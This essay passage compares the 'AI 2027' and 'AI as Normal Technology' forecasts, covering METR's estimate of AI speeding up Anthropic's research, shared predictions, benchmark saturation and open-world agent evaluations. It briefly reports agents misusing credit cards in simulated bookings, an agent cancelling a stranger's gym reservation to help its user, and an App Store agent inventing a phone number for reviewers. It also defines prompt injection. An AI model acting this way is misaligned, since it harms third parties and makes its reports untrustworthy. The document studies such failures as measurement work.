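*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. METR spent 11 weeks on the analysis, looked at internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. If AI accounted for 80 percent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be only 1.3-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it calls the 80 percent figure tentative and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

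Tadepalli's (2026) economist-style objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* start with the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli concludes that this probably matters about as much as AI's help. A 1.24-fold speedup is less than a third of a twofold one on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't quite support that conclusion, but it does make 80 percent look too high.

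Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic, reported uplift reached twelvefold in October 2026. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and few of its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI's question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so this figure leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

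These doubts matter because a lower estimate of how much AI helps today makes the forecast date later, as it did in the August calculation. Tadepalli thinks realistic uplifts would explain an overall speedup of only 1.10 to 1.12 times, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat higher.

Other forecasters accept more of the update. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thinks people should have reacted months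 before METR confirmed what the companies were saying. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who in December 2025 expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The forecast for all white-collar work has less evidence behind it than the one for AI research. METR studied how AI speeds up AI development, and its findings don't show whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at law or medicine too. As Tadepalli points out, many people who expect slow progress already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt, much as Reed does, that other white-collar work would soon follow, and METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds.

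## What do the two sides agree on, and what would tell them apart?

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that contains almost no disagreement about the next few years. It grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET hosted that July. Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, went there to look for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Kapoor and Narayanan revised it until it matched their views.

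### Normal until strong AGI

The agreement depends on the term *strong AGI*, which both sides use to mean "humans in the cloud", or AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as top people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides say AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. People whose tasks are taken over by AI will probably be able to move to other tasks, and companies will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both sides also accept that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

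Some of this agreement follows from the definition of strong AGI. An AI that can do virtually everything could also do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to, so hardly anyone would call it normal. The two sides disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, so they don't think a lab can produce it by making language models bigger. The AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. The team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, if it spends a long time matching top people at most jobs but not every job.

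Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, two to four years later than their medians when *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since shortened their forecasts again. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median. The closest they have come to a date is that they expect there to be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI would by definition match people at nearly every job, so this implies that it won't arrive before about 2075, forty years after Lifland's median.

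The two sides agreed that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, and disagreed only about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor said that even superhuman scores on SWE-bench wouldn't mean that AI could start replacing software engineers. The AI 2027 team still regards RE-Bench and HCAST as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

The two sides also agree on several policy questions: nobody has solved alignment, current AI shouldn't control critical systems, independent auditors should examine frontier models, and a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They disagree about what happens if alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can provide much of the protection, while AI 2027 predicts that those safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

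### The shared predictions at the end of 2026

Both sides expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress so far is on or ahead of that schedule. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

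SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A benchmark can stop being informative because AI has mastered the skill or because the test no longer measures it properly, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

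The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction failed about six months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic reached the same result separately, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

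Both sides got this wrong, but the error counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI 2027 team had accepted the slow picture of early 2029 "only barely", so faster discovery is closer to what they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their thesis concerns what happens after a capability exists, and that a computer can check a proof. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still treated the distinction between checkable and open-ended work as the main one. But in July Narayanan had argued that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, with possible exceptions in narrow domains such as Erdős's problems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is hard to call narrow, because researchers had proved many results about other problems by assuming it was true. Results in sciences that depend on experiments would be a better test of how far this ability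 extends.

The two sides also made a shared prediction that has received less attention. They wrote that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up the research overall "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. METR's disputed estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence against this, although they didn't define "dramatically". If the estimate holds up, the bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than both sides said in 2025, which favours *AI 2027*.

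So far the economy has matched both sides' forecast that the world of early 2029 will look much as it did in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

### Booking a flight to Paris

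The two sides' example of a task that AI might still fail at the end of 2029 was "book me a flight to Paris", on an ordinary website. The standard was a travel agent, who may choose a departure time you dislike but won't send you to London by accident and then tell you that everything went well. An AI could book correctly almost every time and still fail this test if its rare mistakes were of that kind. The AI 2027 side thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

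AI agents don't seem to have reached the travel agent's standard yet. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) found agents misusing credit cards in simulated flight bookings, though it tested models from 2025. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI oversight tools, describes an agent that moved its user up the waiting list for a gym class by cancelling a stranger's reservation.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on a real-world task in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, published in April 2026. They asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. In 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. A person had to step in because the agent lost track of the login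 details it had been given. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers when it could have asked for the real one. The whole job cost about $1,000, but making and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent almost all the rest checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

Narayanan's group has measured this kind of unreliability directly. Across models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. One part of reliability is *consistency*. Suppose two agents each score 70 percent on a benchmark. One always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, and the other has a 70 percent chance on every task. If each tries every task five times, the consistent agent succeeds all five times on 70 percent of the tasks, and the other does so on about 17 percent (0.7⁵). A business could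 safely give the consistent agent the tasks it always gets right, but it would have to supervise the other on every task. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his group looked at distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

If AI systems keep failing at errands, that would be little evidence against either forecast, because both sides said in advance that it wouldn't surprise them. Early success would be much stronger evidence against the normal-technology view.

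### Why a saturated benchmark or a new model decides little

An observation can separate two views only if they assign it different probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | fast view) / P(observation | slow view)

Suppose a reader thinks the two views are equally likely. If both gave benchmark saturation an 80 percent chance, seeing it happen shouldn't change the reader's mind. But suppose the fast view gives a reliable personal assistant by the end of 2027 a 40 percent chance, and the slow view gives it 5 percent. If the assistant appears, an outcome eight times as likely under the fast view, that view's probability rises from 50 to 89 percent. If it doesn't appear, an outcome with a 60 percent chance under the fast view and 95 percent under the slow view, the fast view's probability falls only to 39 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show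 why the absence of a reliable assistant by the end of 2027 would be much weaker evidence than its arrival.

AI developers can also produce high scores easily, because tasks that are easy to score are easy to train on. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do, such as when an agent that could do the job gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

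A single impressive demonstration is also hard to interpret. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in AI as Normal Technology and noted that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. Google hadn't said how many attempts it took to write the prompt, or reported any check on whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. It also hadn't released the code or the logs. Kapoor and colleagues still counted the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. That seems right, though a single demonstration can't establish much more.

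A single model release also does little to tell the two sides apart, because each side's forecast allows for good and bad releases along the way. The forecasts in AI 2027 depend on growth rates, which take several models to estimate, and the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" depends on how people use models after release.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

In April 2025, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would count as evidence against the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Narayanan objected that forecasting sites make such questions very narrow. He preferred to collect many indicators and judge which worldview fits them better. Cotra then proposed specific observations, and Narayanan accepted several as strong evidence.

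| Observation | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sends emails and books flights | Agents can do such errands but still make mistakes that need watching |
| An agent that is reliable at shopping or planning a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell | Close in one case: the App Store agent needed one avoidable intervention, at a cost of $1,000 |
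| A real-world skill that developers teach an AI almost entirely in a lab, such as interviewing a client and drafting a good legal complaint | No clear example |
| AI companies that let AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money | Partial: Anthropic says people make under 10 percent of the decisions about direction in its incremental research |

Narayanan said the general assistant "would significantly change my evaluation". He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected such assistants within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, poor understanding of context, and *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in an email tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. If they overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to know how it had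 happened so quickly. By July 2026 he thought an agent could be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle high-stakes work, but could combine only two of the three. An assistant that spends its owner's money unsupervised needs all three.

Cotra and Narayanan disagree about why agents are unreliable. Narayanan thinks developers have to remove errors by collecting experience in each real setting. Cotra suspects that agents lack one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If so, reliability could improve in many jobs at once when AI reaches human level at those abilities. Narayanan thinks slow improvement is most likely but has conceded that it isn't logically necessary. It would support Cotra's view if agents became reliable at about the same time in coding and in fields where developers have collected little data.

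The laboratory test in the table addresses the same question. AI companies hope that long practice in games, code and simulations will carry over to messier work, so that a model needs thousands of examples of legal work instead of millions. Narayanan tried a simple version of this test. He asked each new model to play rock-paper-scissors and let it go first, so he won every time. When he asked the models why he was so good, they suggested, for example, that he must be good at reading robot minds. They hadn't grasped that players take turns in a chat but move at the same time in the real game. He doubted that better reasoning would make up for such gaps, but said experimental evidence could persuade him.

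The last row of the table matters most for *AI 2027*. Cotra mainly worries that AI companies will use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research and leave the rest of the economy until later. She argues that the most cautious adopters determine when AI has changed every job, but the first dangerous effects could come from a single place. In that case, ordinary economic statistics would look the same under both forecasts until shortly before the change, and the evidence to look for would be inside the companies. Narayanan agreed that seeing AI companies defer to AI so broadly would be "really strong evidence", and he supported rules that would make companies disclose it. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic came closer to such disclosure than anything before it, even with the redactions.

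### The metrics promised in 2025

The two sides ended their joint essay by saying they were working on metrics that would show early on which future was arriving. No joint set seems to have appeared by December 2026, and each side has developed its own. Lifland and colleagues rely mostly on coding uplift, while Narayanan and Kapoor measure reliability, adoption and performance on open-ended work.

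CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a newer project, has taken on much of the early-warning role that Narayanan and Kapoor had planned for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It began in April 2026 with the App Store test. Each of its *open-world evaluations* gives an agent one long task in real conditions. People may help with incidental obstacles if they record it, and researchers then read the agent's logs in detail. The aim is to learn what agents can do at their best before the ability becomes cheap and common. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

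CRUX can't compare models reliably with only one or two runs per task. The researchers also have to make many judgement calls, and they have a known position in the debate. As a safeguard, the coauthors write down their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Kapoor and his colleagues chose collaborators with a range of views, but none of them wrote AI 2027. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says it wants "adversarial collaborators" for future studies. Recruiting Lifland or Kokotajlo would be the obvious way to keep the promise of joint metrics.

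The two sides come closest to measuring the same thing in AI research, where their results currently differ. METR's estimate suggests that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, while expert reviewers in CRUX's second study rejected both papers that agents wrote. If companies keep accelerating through 2027 while reviewers keep rejecting agents' papers, then small, checkable improvements were enough to speed up research, and AI 2027 was right to rely on them. If reviewers start accepting the papers but progress doesn't speed up, the limits are computing power or real-world data, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.
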